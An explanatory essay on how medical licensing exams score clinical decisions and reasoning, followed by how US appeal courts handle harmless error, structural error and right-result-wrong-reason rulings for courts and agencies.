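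Two senior officials then review the result. These conditions make an unsafe mark worse than an ordinary zero. The pass mark for the reasoning part is usually about 58%. Suppose a candidate gets 0 on one case and 6.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 58.5%. The candidate passes this part if the zero is an ordinary one, but fails if it is an unsafe mark, because 58.5% is not far enough above the pass mark. With 7 on each of the other nine, the total would be 63%, and the candidate could pass after the review even with an unsafe mark.

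The European rule is much stricter than ABEM's cap on a single scale, but it applies to fewer cases. It also depends on the examiner recognising a catastrophe, whereas an ABEM examiner had a list of actions to look for. At AOBEM, the osteopathic emergency board in the United States, a candidate who fails two of the eight clinical cases fails the whole exam, whatever the final score. Serious errors of omission or commission are also grounds for failure.

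Another approach is to mark each step separately, without failing a candidate for a mistake in any one of them. In the British radiology oral, examiners assess observation and clinical reasoning as different skills, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *FRCR Part 2B Radiology CR2B scoring system*. A candidate who spots a shadow on a lung but draws the wrong conclusion can get credit for observation and lose it for reasoning.

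### Why boards dropped patient management problems

Written exams once tested decisions through patient management problems, which gave candidates a patient's story and long lists of questions, tests and treatments to choose from. Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills*, report that one problem could take up to 90 minutes. The format was popular because it looked like real practice.

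The American Board of Internal Medicine added up the weights of the options each candidate selected. An essential action typically earned 10 points and a useful but inessential one earned 5. An unnecessary but harmless action lost 2 points, an expensive or somewhat dangerous one lost 6, and a dangerous one lost 12. *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, by Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, reports these weights in a study of the board's exams from 1980 to 1982.

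This additive rubric is flawed because points for harmless extras can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous act. One candidate selects four essential actions and stops, scoring 40. Another selects the same four, three useful extras and one dangerous treatment, and scores 40 + 15 − 12 = 43. Farmer and Page list this among the main complaints, saying that the scoring often rewarded candidates for gathering a lot of data when it should have rewarded good decisions. Experienced doctors also failed to outscore junior ones by the expected margin.

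Patient management problems were also inefficient. Norcini and colleagues calculated that four hours of testing gave a reliability of 0.63 to 0.70 for these problems and 0.85 to 0.88 for the multiple-choice questions combined. They compared both formats with ratings by the directors of the candidates' training programmes. The two formats' predictions of those ratings mostly overlapped, and the patient management problems added little of their own. Norcini and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have missed some part of clinical skill that the problems did measure, but a board that wanted to keep the format had little evidence to support it.

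Doctors who do well on one case often do badly on the next. According to the Medical Council of Canada's guide for question writers, *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), any two problems typically share less than 10 to 15% of the variation in performance. A candidate's score on an exam with a few long cases therefore depends heavily on which cases they get.

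### Key features

In the 1980s Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed testing only a case's key features, which are the steps that decide whether the doctor handles it well, or that candidates are most likely to get wrong. Each case then takes a few minutes. The Canadian guide estimates that half a day is enough for 30 to 40 key-features cases, but only 10 to 12 patient management problems. Farmer and Page report a potential reliability of 0.8 for four hours of testing.

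In one of the guide's examples, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant has heavy, painless bleeding. The likely cause is placenta previa, in which the placenta lies low in the womb, and an internal examination could cause fatal bleeding. Candidates write one diagnosis and then select their next steps from a list of 16. Four key features are worth 1 point each: naming placenta previa, not doing a pelvic examination, not sending the woman home, and ordering a pelvic ultrasound. The case score is the average of the four. Candidates who select more than six steps lose all three points for the question on next steps, so they can't gain by ticking everything.

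A candidate who names the disease correctly but then selects the pelvic examination, which could kill the patient, can still get 0.75. A candidate who gets the diagnosis wrong but makes all the right choices can get the same score. This seems far too generous to the first candidate.

Examining bodies can be stricter. Farmer and Page say that a dangerous answer may forfeit all the marks for its question. In the pregnancy case, the candidate would lose all 3 points for the second question and finish on 0.25. Their own example is a cook at a long-term care facility who has severe diarrhoea. Candidates choose up to four follow-up measures and earn a mark for each of the four correct ones, such as notifying the public health authority. Anyone who also chooses giving immune globulin to the facility's patients gets 0 for that question. The forfeit doesn't affect the rest of the case, and they advise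 against negative marks because these may only separate bold candidates from cautious ones.

Key-features questions test the steps a candidate takes but not the reasons for them. The Canadian guide restricts the questions to actions and decisions "as opposed to the reasoning behind the action or decision". This keeps scoring quick and consistent, but in the pregnancy case, a candidate who knows that a pelvic examination is dangerous earns the same point as one who never thought of doing it.

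The Medical Council of Canada introduced key-features cases into its licensing exam in 1992 and has now removed them. In *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023), the council said that it would drop all 38 cases to shorten the exam, and that it expected faster results. The exam has been entirely multiple choice since April 2025, according to the council's *June 2025 update* (2025).

The council says that multiple-choice questions still test decision-making. The results of Norcini and colleagues give this some support, although their study compared multiple choice with the older, longer problems. But the council's own 2012 guide reports that questions with written answers identified weak candidates better than questions with a list of options. Convenience was a large part of the decision, and the announcement gives no evidence that key features had failed as a measure.

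### Simulated cases on a computer

The case simulations in the US medical licensing exam grew out of a project at the National Board of Medical Examiners. Candidates typed their orders into a computer with no list of options to prompt them, and the computer matched the orders against 3,000 recognised actions. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* (Julian, 1990) describes the early scoring, in which a committee decided which actions were essential and which the candidate should avoid. Candidates gained or lost credit accordingly, with partial credit for acting at the right time and in the right order.

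In the meningitis example, both candidates order the same antibiotics, but one orders them late. Scoring only a list of their actions would give them equal credit, while the simulation could give the late candidate less. The simulation still could not directly score the candidates' reasons.

In the field tests, the average correlation between scores on two cases was 0.35, so scores on one case accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores on another. This is close to the Canadian figure. Eight cases together gave a reliability of 0.80 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 0.75 in surgery.

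The scoring committees also looked for actions that good candidates handled in unexpected ways. In Julian's example, the key required two actions in sequence, but high scorers had requested both at once. The committee then had to consider whether the candidates or the key was wrong. Such checks are useful for any detailed rubric, because its writers may mistake one acceptable order of work for the only one.

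### Checklists and overall ratings

Detailed rubrics can also penalise expertise. In many practical exams, an examiner watches the candidate see an actor playing a patient, and uses a checklist to record what the candidate asks and does. The examiner may also rate the overall quality of the performance.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared checklist scores with overall ratings in a psychiatry OSCE, an exam in which candidates move between short practical stations. The candidates were 14 clinical clerks (medical students), 14 residents and 14 family physicians. The family physicians had the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

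A likely explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and skip questions that no longer matter, and a checklist gives no credit for rightly leaving a question out. The study does not prove that the shorter interviews were better, since experienced doctors may also skip questions they should ask, and an examiner may rate someone highly just for seeming confident. The study also had only two stations and 14 people in each group, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

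Wood and Pugh, researchers in Ottawa, later tested that rule with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of a nine-station exam. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. Only the ratings rose at one station, and the other 13 showed neither pattern. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive to training as ratings at most stations, and that examiners should choose between them based on the exam's purpose.

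The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Hodges and colleagues found the reversal among practising doctors and Wood and Pugh tested nobody beyond residency. A checklist may track progress well while trainees are learning to be thorough, then stop doing so once they know what to leave out. Most people who sit a first board exam have just finished residency, so the Ottawa results are the better guide for that exam. For doctors with years of practice, the earlier study is a good reason not to rely on a checklist alone.

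Scoring by critical actions or key features reduces the problem because candidates earn credit only for steps that even an expert should not skip. But it misses many smaller differences between candidates that an overall rating can pick up.

### Checking the reasons behind credited answers

If right answers nearly always came with sound reasoning, boards could grade only the answers. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, studied how often right answers came with sound reasoning in one type of exam. A script concordance test describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment, and then adds a new finding. The student rates how the finding changes the likelihood or appropriateness of the suggestion, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). In one example, a man has chest pain and shortness of breath, and the suggested diagnosis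 is a blood clot in the lung. The new finding is that his right leg is swollen with dilated veins.

A panel of experts answers the same questions as the students, who get credit for agreeing with them. If seven of ten experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1 mark, 2/7 of a mark and 1/7 of a mark respectively. The other two answers earn nothing. This scoring allows for disagreement between experts, but students don't have to give reasons for their answers.

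Wan and colleagues asked 209 medical students to write down their reasons before choosing each answer. Of 2,379 answers that earned full or partial credit, only 10 (about 0.4%) rested on faulty reasoning. Braun and colleagues found a much higher rate with virtual patients, where 8% of correct diagnoses lacked a correct explanation.

The difference may lie in the tasks. Wan and colleagues used simple cases and changed or discarded any question that the experts answered inconsistently. Each question asked about the effect of one finding, whereas Braun's students had to work through a whole case, which gave them more chances to make a mistake and still name the right disease. Writing the reasons first may also have made the students think more carefully than they would in an ordinary exam.

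Knowing the scores may also have influenced Wan's judgments of the reasoning, because Wan sorted the explanations into categories that combined the two. Only 3% of the 322 explanations that Wan judged faulty led to an answer that earned credit. On a question like the example above, a student who picked at random would get some credit 60% of the time, because three of the five possible answers earn something. The gap may instead be real, with faulty reasoning leading students to wrong answers on such questions. For example, a student who thinks that a swollen leg makes a clot less likely will choose a negative number.

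The students came from one school and volunteered for a practice test. They were probably not unusually strong, because their average score of 69% was close to the 67% average in the later real exam. The study gives good grounds for thinking that such students usually have sound reasons for answers that earn credit on simple, well-edited questions, but it is poor evidence about complicated cases or about a board candidate who has memorised routines.

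The explanations also exposed a fault in one question. In it, a man had had stomach pain for three days, and antacids relieved it. The experts thought this made an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) much less appropriate. Many students assumed the pain had lasted or come back, chose the opposite answer and got no credit. Wan and colleagues rewrote the case to make clear that the man had never had similar pain before.

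## How appeal courts decide whether an error mattered

When a convicted defendant complains that the trial judge or the prosecutor broke a legal rule, appeal judges usually have to decide after the trial whether the error mattered. The writers of a medical exam, by contrast, can decide in advance which mistakes will fail a candidate. Appeal judges work from the written record and don't hear the witnesses again. Even when they agree that someone broke a rule, they often let the conviction stand, because courts in the United States disregard errors they consider harmless.

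### How the doctrine began

Courts used to be much stricter about errors. Greabe (2016), in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, describes how English judges in the nineteenth century came to order new trials in almost every case where they found one. Parliament told them to stop in 1873 and again in 1907, and they largely ignored both laws. American appeal courts did much the same. A defence lawyer who expected to lose therefore had a reason to provoke errors, since one mistake in the record could win the client a second trial.

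In 1919 Congress told federal courts to disregard technical errors that did not affect "the substantial rights of the parties". The current law drops the word "technical", so it covers serious errors too. Neither version includes a test for whether an error had an effect, and the Supreme Court has supplied the tests case by case.

### Who has to show what

An appeal court first asks whether there was an error. Trial judges have discretion over many matters, so a ruling may be lawful even if the appeal judges would have decided differently.

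The court then asks whether the defence objected at the time. An objection gives the trial judge a chance to correct the error, and a stricter test for defendants who did not object discourages lawyers from saving a mistake for the appeal. In federal courts, such a defendant normally has to show that the error was obvious and that there is a reasonable probability it changed the result. Even then, the appeal judges will usually correct the error only if it seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings.

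If the defence did object, the court next decides whether the error is structural. Courts generally reverse for structural errors without examining their effect, but few errors qualify. For all others, the test depends on the type of error and the stage of the case.

In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a conviction can survive an ordinary legal error only if the judges can say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the jury. The government had charged 32 people with a single conspiracy to obtain housing loans by fraud, but its evidence showed at least eight separate schemes, linked only by a broker named Simon Brown. The jury heard about all of them and found seven defendants guilty. A lower court upheld the convictions, partly because it thought the defendants' guilt was obvious, but the Supreme Court reversed them.

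The Court set a stricter test for violations of the Constitution in *Chapman v. California* (1967). A jury had convicted Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale of robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither had testified, and the prosecutor kept inviting the jury to treat their silence as a sign of guilt, which the Constitution forbids. The Court refused to make reversal automatic for every constitutional error, as Chapman and Teale had argued it should, but held that the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The prosecution had a reasonably strong case but failed this test, because fair-minded jurors might have acquitted if they had not heard the comments.

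A prisoner convicted in a state court can later ask a federal court to review the case. The federal court then applies a test from the Supreme Court's *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993) that is easier for the state to meet. The prisoner gets no relief unless the error had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict. Lessnick (2025), in *Structurally Harmless*, says the prisoner must demonstrate this effect. But under *O'Neal v. McAninch* (1995), a judge in grave doubt about the effect must rule for the prisoner.

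The main rules in federal courts are therefore:

| Situation | What has to be shown | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, with an objection | The error did not substantially sway the verdict | Usually the prosecution |
| Constitutional error, with an objection | Beyond a reasonable doubt, the error did not contribute to the verdict | The prosecution |
| Error with no objection | The error was obvious and had a reasonable probability of changing the result | The defendant |
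| Constitutional error, on later federal review of a state conviction | The error had a substantial and injurious effect | The prisoner, who wins if the judge is in grave doubt |
| Structural error, with an objection | Nothing about its effect | Nobody |

These differences matter most when the record leaves the judges unsure. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the jury would have acquitted without the error. Courts don't put numbers on these tests, but 10% looks like a reasonable doubt, so the defendant should win if the error was constitutional and their lawyer objected to it at trial. If the lawyer forgot to object to the same error, the defendant would probably lose, because 10% seems too low to count as a reasonable probability of a different result.

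State courts can also set their own tests for errors of state law. Connecticut, for example, required a defendant to show that it was "reasonably probable" that a faulty jury instruction had affected the outcome (Wetmore, *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity*, 2026).

### Errors that bring automatic reversal

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court divided constitutional errors into two groups. A trial error happens while the two sides are presenting their cases, so appeal judges can weigh it against the rest of the evidence. A structural error is a defect in how the trial is set up, such as a biased judge. Appeal judges can't weigh that bias against the evidence, because it could have affected every ruling.

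While in prison, Oreste Fulminante confessed to a murder. A fellow inmate, secretly an FBI informant, had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. The justices considered the confession coerced. One majority held that admitting a coerced confession is a trial error and so can be harmless, but a different majority held that the error was not harmless in this case. The prosecution also had a second confession, which Fulminante had supposedly made to the informant's future wife, but she had a motive to lie because she wanted favourable treatment for herself and her husband.

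In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the Court gave three reasons for calling an error structural, and any one of them can be enough. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Maund* (2026) restates them with examples.

- The right protects something other than an accurate verdict. A defendant may insist on acting as their own lawyer, for instance, and will often do worse as a result. If judges asked whether refusing this request had hurt the defendant's chances, the answer would usually be no, and the right would be worth nothing.
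- The effect is too hard to measure. If a judge wrongly stops a defendant from hiring a particular lawyer, nobody can know what that lawyer would have done differently.
- The error always makes a trial fundamentally unfair, as when a court denies a lawyer to a defendant who can't afford one.

Like a gate in a marking scheme, a structural error cancels the verdict however good the rest of the trial was, but it does so reliably only if someone raises the error in time. In Weaver's case, court officers had kept the public out of the courtroom during jury selection. This was a structural error, but Weaver's lawyer did not object. When Weaver complained years later that the lawyer had been incompetent, the Court required him to show that the closure had harmed him, which he could not do. It is also unsettled whether structural errors bring automatic reversal when a federal court reviews a state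 conviction. Lower courts assume that they do, but Lessnick argues that, out of respect for the state's judgment, the prisoner should have to pass the *Brecht* test.

In *Maund*, two courts disagreed about whether an error belonged in the structural group. A jury in Tennessee convicted three men over a murder-for-hire plot. More than two months later, the trial judge discovered that the jury room had contained ten exhibits never admitted as evidence, and that three admitted exhibits were missing. The most important of the ten was a recording in which one defendant, Bryon Brockway, said that another, Adam Carey, had not known what was going on. The judge decided that the error's effects were "simply too hard to measure", called it structural and ordered a new trial.

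The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Tennessee and three other states, reversed that decision in February 2026. It pointed out that courts regularly assess how improper material, including news reports and rumours of racial bias, affects jurors. It then found the error harmless for all three men. The recording had probably helped Carey, who said he didn't know about the plot. Brockway had a better complaint, because his defence was that Carey had acted alone, but the judges considered one sentence insignificant compared with Brockway's own recorded discussion of the crime.

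The trial judge's view had some support in earlier case law. In 1996 another federal appeal court found structural error where a judge had sent fourteen unplayed tapes to the jury room over the defence's objections. The Sixth Circuit distinguished that case on the ground that the judge had given up control of the trial, whereas the mix-up in Tennessee was an accident. This distinction is weak if the question is how hard the error's effect is to measure, because the reason a recording reached the jurors doesn't change how it influences them. The number and content of the recordings are better reasons for treating the cases differently.

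### Influence on the verdict and proof of guilt

Judges applying the tests in *Kotteakos* and *Chapman* are supposed to ask whether the error influenced the jury. They can easily ask instead whether the remaining evidence proves the defendant guilty, which can give the opposite answer.

An appeal court's decision can depend on whether it asks if an error influenced the verdict or if the other evidence proves guilt. Suppose jurors hear an inadmissible confession, ask the judge to read it again, and convict ten minutes later. The confession clearly influenced the verdict, but the prosecution also had the defendant's fingerprints on the weapon, and the other evidence might prove guilt by itself. In a second trial, the whole case rests on one uncertain eyewitness, and the prosecutor improperly mentions an old parking fine. The fine almost certainly made no difference, but the remaining evidence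 is weak. A court that asks about influence would reverse the first conviction and uphold the second, while a court that asks about guilt would uphold the first and might well reverse the second.

In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the Supreme Court explained why the first question is the right one. The trial judge had given the jury a faulty definition of reasonable doubt. The Constitution gives a defendant the right to a jury's verdict, and these jurors had never found him guilty under the correct standard. If appeal judges upheld the conviction because the evidence was strong, they would be inventing a verdict that no jury had reached, so the Court held that the error was structural.

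Six years later, *Neder v. United States* (1999) seemed to allow what *Sullivan* had ruled out. Ellis Neder was tried for tax fraud, which requires a material false statement, meaning one important enough to matter to the tax authorities. The judge decided whether Neder's statements were material instead of leaving that to the jury. Neder had failed to report more than $5 million of income and never argued that the sum was immaterial. The Supreme Court held the error harmless because any rational jury would have found the statements material.

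One can reconcile the two cases by looking at how many of the jury's findings the error affected. The instruction in *Sullivan* affected every finding, while the jury in *Neder* had properly decided everything except one point that nobody disputed. But the judges in *Neder* still supplied a finding that the jury never made. Justice Scalia, who had written the opinion in *Sullivan*, dissented from this part of *Neder*. Greabe also cites the legal scholar Roger Fairfax, who argues that such rulings undermine the jury's role.

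Courts have good reason to look at the other evidence even when they are asking only whether an error influenced the jury. Jurors give no reasons, so judges have to infer what moved them, and a small error is less likely to have moved them if the rest of the case was strong. It becomes a problem when judges use the evidence to reach their own verdict instead of to infer the jury's thinking, and it is often hard to tell from an opinion which they have done. The Appeal's *Harmless Error Explained* describes a case in which a detective gave racist testimony against Garcia-Lagunas. Two of three judges upheld the conviction because they thought it "beyond clear" that the jury would have convicted without the testimony. They presented this as a conclusion about the jury, but based it on the strength of the evidence against him and the weakness of his defence.

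The Supreme Court's decision in *Whitton v. Dixon* (2026) depended on the difference between whether an error influenced the jury and whether the defendant was guilty. In the 1990s a Florida jury convicted Gary Whitton of stabbing a friend to death. One witness, Jake Ozio, testified that he had overheard Whitton confess in jail, and that he himself had no criminal history. The second claim was false, and the state had the juvenile records that proved it. A federal appeal court upheld the conviction because it accepted that the evidence was overwhelming even without Ozio's testimony. In explaining why, it mentioned that a DNA test done after the trial had matched blood on Whitton's boots to the victim. At the trial, a DNA analyst had said that the blood did not match.

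The Supreme Court set this decision aside on 1 June 2026. A DNA test that did not yet exist could not have influenced the jury, so its result did not show how much Ozio's testimony had mattered. The Court expressed no view on whether the trial evidence was strong enough, and told the appeal court to reconsider the case without the DNA.

A DNA match is about the best evidence a criminal case can offer on whether the verdict was right. Under *Whitton*, it is irrelevant to whether an error influenced that verdict, much as olympiad markers don't let a correct answer make up for a gap in a proof.

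Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito in most of the dissent, thought the Court was objecting to something trivial, because any mistake by the appeal court was itself harmless. The appeal court had devoted one and a half sentences of a 64-page opinion to the new test, and Thomas thought it could delete those words and reissue almost the same opinion. The remaining evidence still included blood that had run down inside Whitton's boots, which he could not explain, the false licence plate number given to the motel, and a ticket for a car wash at 2:37 on the night of the murder. Whitton had also never raised this complaint in the state courts, which normally prevents a federal court from granting relief.

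Thomas may be right about how the case will end. But the appeal court had used the DNA to support its assessment of the trial evidence, and a reader can't be sure how much weight the court gave it. Like the *Chapman* court with a California jury, the majority refused to assume that improper material had no effect on the appeal court. Thomas's strongest point is the one about the state courts, because that obstacle doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the evidence.

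### Whether judges can set an error aside

To decide whether an error was harmless, judges have to imagine the trial without the error after reading about it. Wallace and Kassin tested this in *Harmless Error Analysis* (2012) by giving 132 judges one of six versions of a murder case summary. The summary included either no confession, a confession from a low-pressure interrogation, or one from a high-pressure interrogation, and the other evidence was either weak or strong.

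The judges recognised that the high-pressure confession was coerced and should not have been in evidence. But when the other evidence was weak, judges who read about it were still significantly more likely to vote guilty than judges whose summary contained no confession.

Wallace and Kassin also asked the judges explicitly what verdict they would reach without the confession, and the judges were then able to set it aside. Kassin had been more pessimistic in an earlier review of the research, *Confession Evidence*, writing that appeal courts could not be expected to judge reasonably whether a coerced confession had been harmless. The experiment suggests that how a court puts the question matters a great deal, and that judges should state a verdict on the remaining evidence before discussing whether the error was serious.

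This is only a partial defence of harmless-error review. The judges reported how they would vote themselves, which is closer to the question about guilt than to the question about influence. Predicting what a jury would have done is a different task, and jurors can't always say what influenced them. In *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (Kassin and Sukel, 1997), a confession made mock jurors more likely to convict even when they said it had not influenced them. Real appeal judges also read a long record, know that another court has already found the defendant guilty, and may be reluctant to overturn that verdict.

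### Innocent people whose appeals failed

Judges seldom learn whether they were right to call an error harmless. DNA exonerations are an exception, at least on the question of guilt. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Courts had issued written decisions on the earlier appeals of 133 of them. In 43 of these cases (32%), a court ruled that an error was harmless. In 21 (16%), a court agreed that the defendant had a valid complaint and rejected it only because the error was harmless. In 13 (10%), a court called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming".

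Garrett compared people exonerated by DNA tests with people convicted of similar crimes who had not had DNA tests. Outside death penalty cases, 11 of 121 exonerees had won a reversal that survived further appeals, compared with 12 of 121 people in the other group. Courts also used the word "overwhelming" about as often for the exonerees (10%) as for the comparison group (8%). Some people in the comparison group may also have been innocent, but it is unlikely that nearly all were. Appeal judges apparently had little ability to identify innocent people from the record.

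The comparison group had a lower rate of harmless-error rulings, at 26%. But the exonerees filed more appeals after their first one failed, which gave courts more chances to make such a ruling, and their figure includes death penalty cases while the comparison group's does not. The difference therefore does not show that the doctrine works especially badly for innocent people.

A defendant's innocence does not prove that a trial error influenced the jury. James Tillman spent 16 years in prison for a rape in Connecticut before DNA testing cleared him. On appeal, he had complained about the judge's instructions on the victim's identification of him, and the court decided that better instructions would not have changed the result. Wetmore takes the DNA evidence as proof that the trial errors contributed to the conviction. But the victim's identification was sincere, though wrong, and the jury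 might have believed her whatever the judge said, so the court could have been right about the instructions even though the verdict was wrong.

Christopher Tapp's case is more damaging to the doctrine. Police in Idaho questioned Tapp repeatedly about a murder, fed him details of the crime and obtained a confession. In 2001 an appeal court agreed that some of his statements were inadmissible, but found the error harmless because he had made similar admissions in later interviews. DNA from the scene had already excluded him, and in 2019 genetic genealogy led to another man, who confessed. The court had treated the later admissions as independent support, but they came from the same series of interrogations. Setting an error aside and weighing the remaining evidence works only if that evidence does not depend on the error.

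Two courts can also read much the same record very differently. Ron Williamson was sentenced to death in Oklahoma. The state appeal court found that other evidence, including an account of a dream that prosecutors presented as a confession, outweighed the errors in his trial. A federal court later overturned the conviction and said the case against him was weak. DNA tests then identified the killer as Glenn Gore, a prosecution witness.

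### The case for keeping the doctrine

Few trials are free of error, because a judge may have to make hundreds of quick rulings. Automatic reversal would bring back the problem that Congress tried to solve in 1919, and each retrial takes money and court time from other cases. In *Maund*, automatic reversal would have meant retrying all three men for a double murder because of a remark that probably helped one of them and was barely relevant to another.

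A stricter rule could also weaken the rights it is meant to protect. If every violation led to a new trial, judges might avoid ordering one by finding no violation. Greabe cites several scholars who think that automatic reversal already causes courts to define structural rights too narrowly. Under harmless-error review, a court can leave the conviction in place and still say that the prosecutor broke the rules, which gives later courts a precedent.

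These are good reasons to overlook errors that had no effect, but much weaker reasons to let judges replace the jury's verdict with their own opinion of the evidence, especially when Garrett's figures suggest that judges' confidence in a defendant's guilt is unreliable. Greabe would use one test for all errors and reverse unless it was highly probable that the error did not affect the judgment. Courts could also reverse to defend basic constitutional values, for example after racial discrimination or deliberate misconduct by officials, even if the result would have been the same. Wetmore wants judges to pay more attention to the kinds of evidence that often convict innocent people, such as mistaken identifications and false confessions, and to send doubtful cases back for a hearing. *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error* (2015) proposes showing mock jurors the case with and without the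 error.

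## When a court may uphold a right result given for a wrong reason

Juries give no reasons, but trial judges often do, especially when they rule on a point of law or decide a case without a jury. If an appeal court in the United States finds that a judge reached the right result for a bad reason, it may uphold the result for a better one. But if a government agency gives a bad reason for a decision, a court will normally send the decision back, even if the agency's lawyers can now offer a good reason.

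### The rule for courts

Under the "right for any reason" rule, the party that won in the lower court may defend the judgment on any ground the record supports, including one that the lower court ignored or rejected. Jeffrey Anderson, in *Right for Any Reason* (2023), finds American courts stating this rule as early as the 1820s. The Supreme Court called the rule settled in 1924, in a case about the American Railway Express Company. The Court considered the company's alternative arguments but rejected them.

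The rule did help a prisoner in *Thigpen v. Roberts* (1984). Barry Joe Roberts caused a fatal crash and was convicted of reckless driving and other minor offences. While he was appealing, a grand jury indicted him for manslaughter over the same crash, and he got twenty years. A federal appeal court ruled for Roberts because it thought the state had prosecuted him twice for the same offence. The Supreme Court upheld that judgment without deciding whether the argument was right. It relied instead on an earlier case, under which courts presume retaliation when a prosecutor brings a more serious charge after such an appeal.

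The winner can't use the rule to get more than the judgment already gave, and appeal judges can't use it to supply a finding of fact that only a jury could make.

### The rule for agencies

The rule for agencies comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the new plan. The Commission found no dishonesty, but it approved the reorganisation only if the managers gave up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust.

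The Supreme Court read the earlier cases and found no such principle. In court, the Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control so much of the timing and the terms. The Court accepted that the Commission had the power to make rules about such trading, but the Commission had not given its experience as a reason when it acted. The Court sent the case back to the Commission, writing that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment".

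### One dispute under both rules

Suppose a ferry company rents space at a private pier. The contract lets the owner end it if the company pays its rent late or carries more than 100 passengers on a trip. The owner ends the contract on both grounds, and the company sues. The trial judge rules for the owner because the rent was late, but rejects the complaint about passengers, believing the limit applies only in winter.

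The appeal court finds that the judge got both points wrong. The rent was on time, but the passenger limit applies all year, and the company admitted at trial that it had carried 130 people one day in July. The appeal court upholds the judgment because the owner had the right to end the contract and a second trial would reach the same result.

Suppose that the pier belongs to the federal government, and the law lets a harbour agency fine a ferry company, suspend its permit or cancel it for late rent or overloading. The agency cancels the permit for late rent, making the same mistake about the date. In court, its lawyers point to the 130 passengers. The court sends the case back to the agency because, although it could lawfully have cancelled the permit for overloading, it never decided that one crowded trip deserved cancellation instead of a fine. The agency may now cancel the permit again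 or choose a milder penalty.

The two rules conflict less than they appear to. The cases ended differently partly because a judge decided one and an agency the other, but also because the agency had more choice. Once the overloading was clear, the contract allowed the judge only one answer, while the agency could choose among three penalties. If the law had required the agency to cancel the permit of any company that overloaded a boat, the court could have upheld the cancellation.

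### What the rule for courts saves and costs

The *Chenery* opinion gives the main argument for the rule for courts, which is that sending a case back to a judge just to have the same decision reinstated for a better reason would be wasteful. Anderson adds that fewer successful appeals should mean fewer appeals. This argument is weak because any rule that made appeals harder to win, including an unfair one, would have the same effect.

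The other argument is that appeal courts review the judgment, which settles what the parties owe each other, rather than the opinion explaining how the judge reached it. In 1879 Georgia's supreme court illustrated this with Oliver Goldsmith's line about a tipsy coachman whose carriage gets home anyway, and Florida's courts still call the principle the "tipsy coachman" rule.

The rule can settle one dispute efficiently but leave the trial judge to repeat a mistake in later cases, because an appeal court that upholds a judgment on a new ground may never say whether the old one was wrong. After *Thigpen*, for example, the lower courts still did not know whether the argument about double prosecution was sound.

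Anderson is more concerned about cases where the new ground needs a lot of work. Appeal judges are badly placed to decide disputed facts from a written record, and if they have to settle a question that no trial judge has considered, the rule may waste effort, although it was meant to save it.

Judges may also supply the winning argument themselves. In *United States v. Campbell* (2022), Erickson Campbell challenged a search in which police had found a gun in his car. On appeal, the government argued that the search was lawful. A panel of judges ruled for the government because the officer had relied in good faith on earlier court decisions, an argument the government had not made in the appeal. The full court decided by 7 votes to 5 that the panel could do this, although the dissenters thought the government had deliberately given up the argument.

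Appeal courts usually refuse to hear an argument that the loser did not make at trial, but they sometimes accept a new one from the winner. Anderson names this rule as one of several that favour the winner. In 2021 federal appeal courts reversed only about 8.2% of the more than 28,000 cases they decided on the merits, but that figure doesn't show how many appeals the rule decided.

Anderson would keep the rule but make it optional. Courts should be more willing to use a new ground if it raises a question of law, the facts are already clear, and both sides have argued it. They should never use one that the winner deliberately gave up. The ferry contract case easily meets these conditions, because the company had admitted the overloading and the only question left was what the contract meant.

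### What sending a case back achieves

The best reason for the *Chenery* rule is that Congress gave the choice to the agency, and judges who uphold a penalty for a reason of their own are in effect choosing the penalty. The rule also stops lawyers from replacing the agency's reasons with better ones. Officials are supposed to weigh the options before they decide, while a lawyer defending the decision looks for whatever argument will win. An explanation written afterwards may be sound without having played any part in the decision, which is also a worry about the explanations AI models give.

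Justice Black, dissenting with two other justices in *Chenery*, thought the Commission's reasons were already clear and that the Court was only making it "use more words". He proved partly right when the Commission reached the same result with fuller reasons and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

The Commission gave its second explanation after it had already decided the case once, so that explanation was open to the same suspicion as the lawyers' argument. Sending a case back makes the responsible officials adopt the new reasons as their own and gives them a chance to change their minds, though it can't guarantee that those reasons are why they reach their decision. This is worth the delay when the outcome is open, as in the ferry case, but much less so when the agency is certain to reach the same decision.

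### When courts excuse an agency's error

Three years after *Chenery*, Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts reviewing agencies to take "due account" of the harmless-error rule. Taken literally, that rule conflicts with *Chenery*, because it lets a flawed decision stand if the flaw did no harm, while *Chenery* sends the decision back to the agency.

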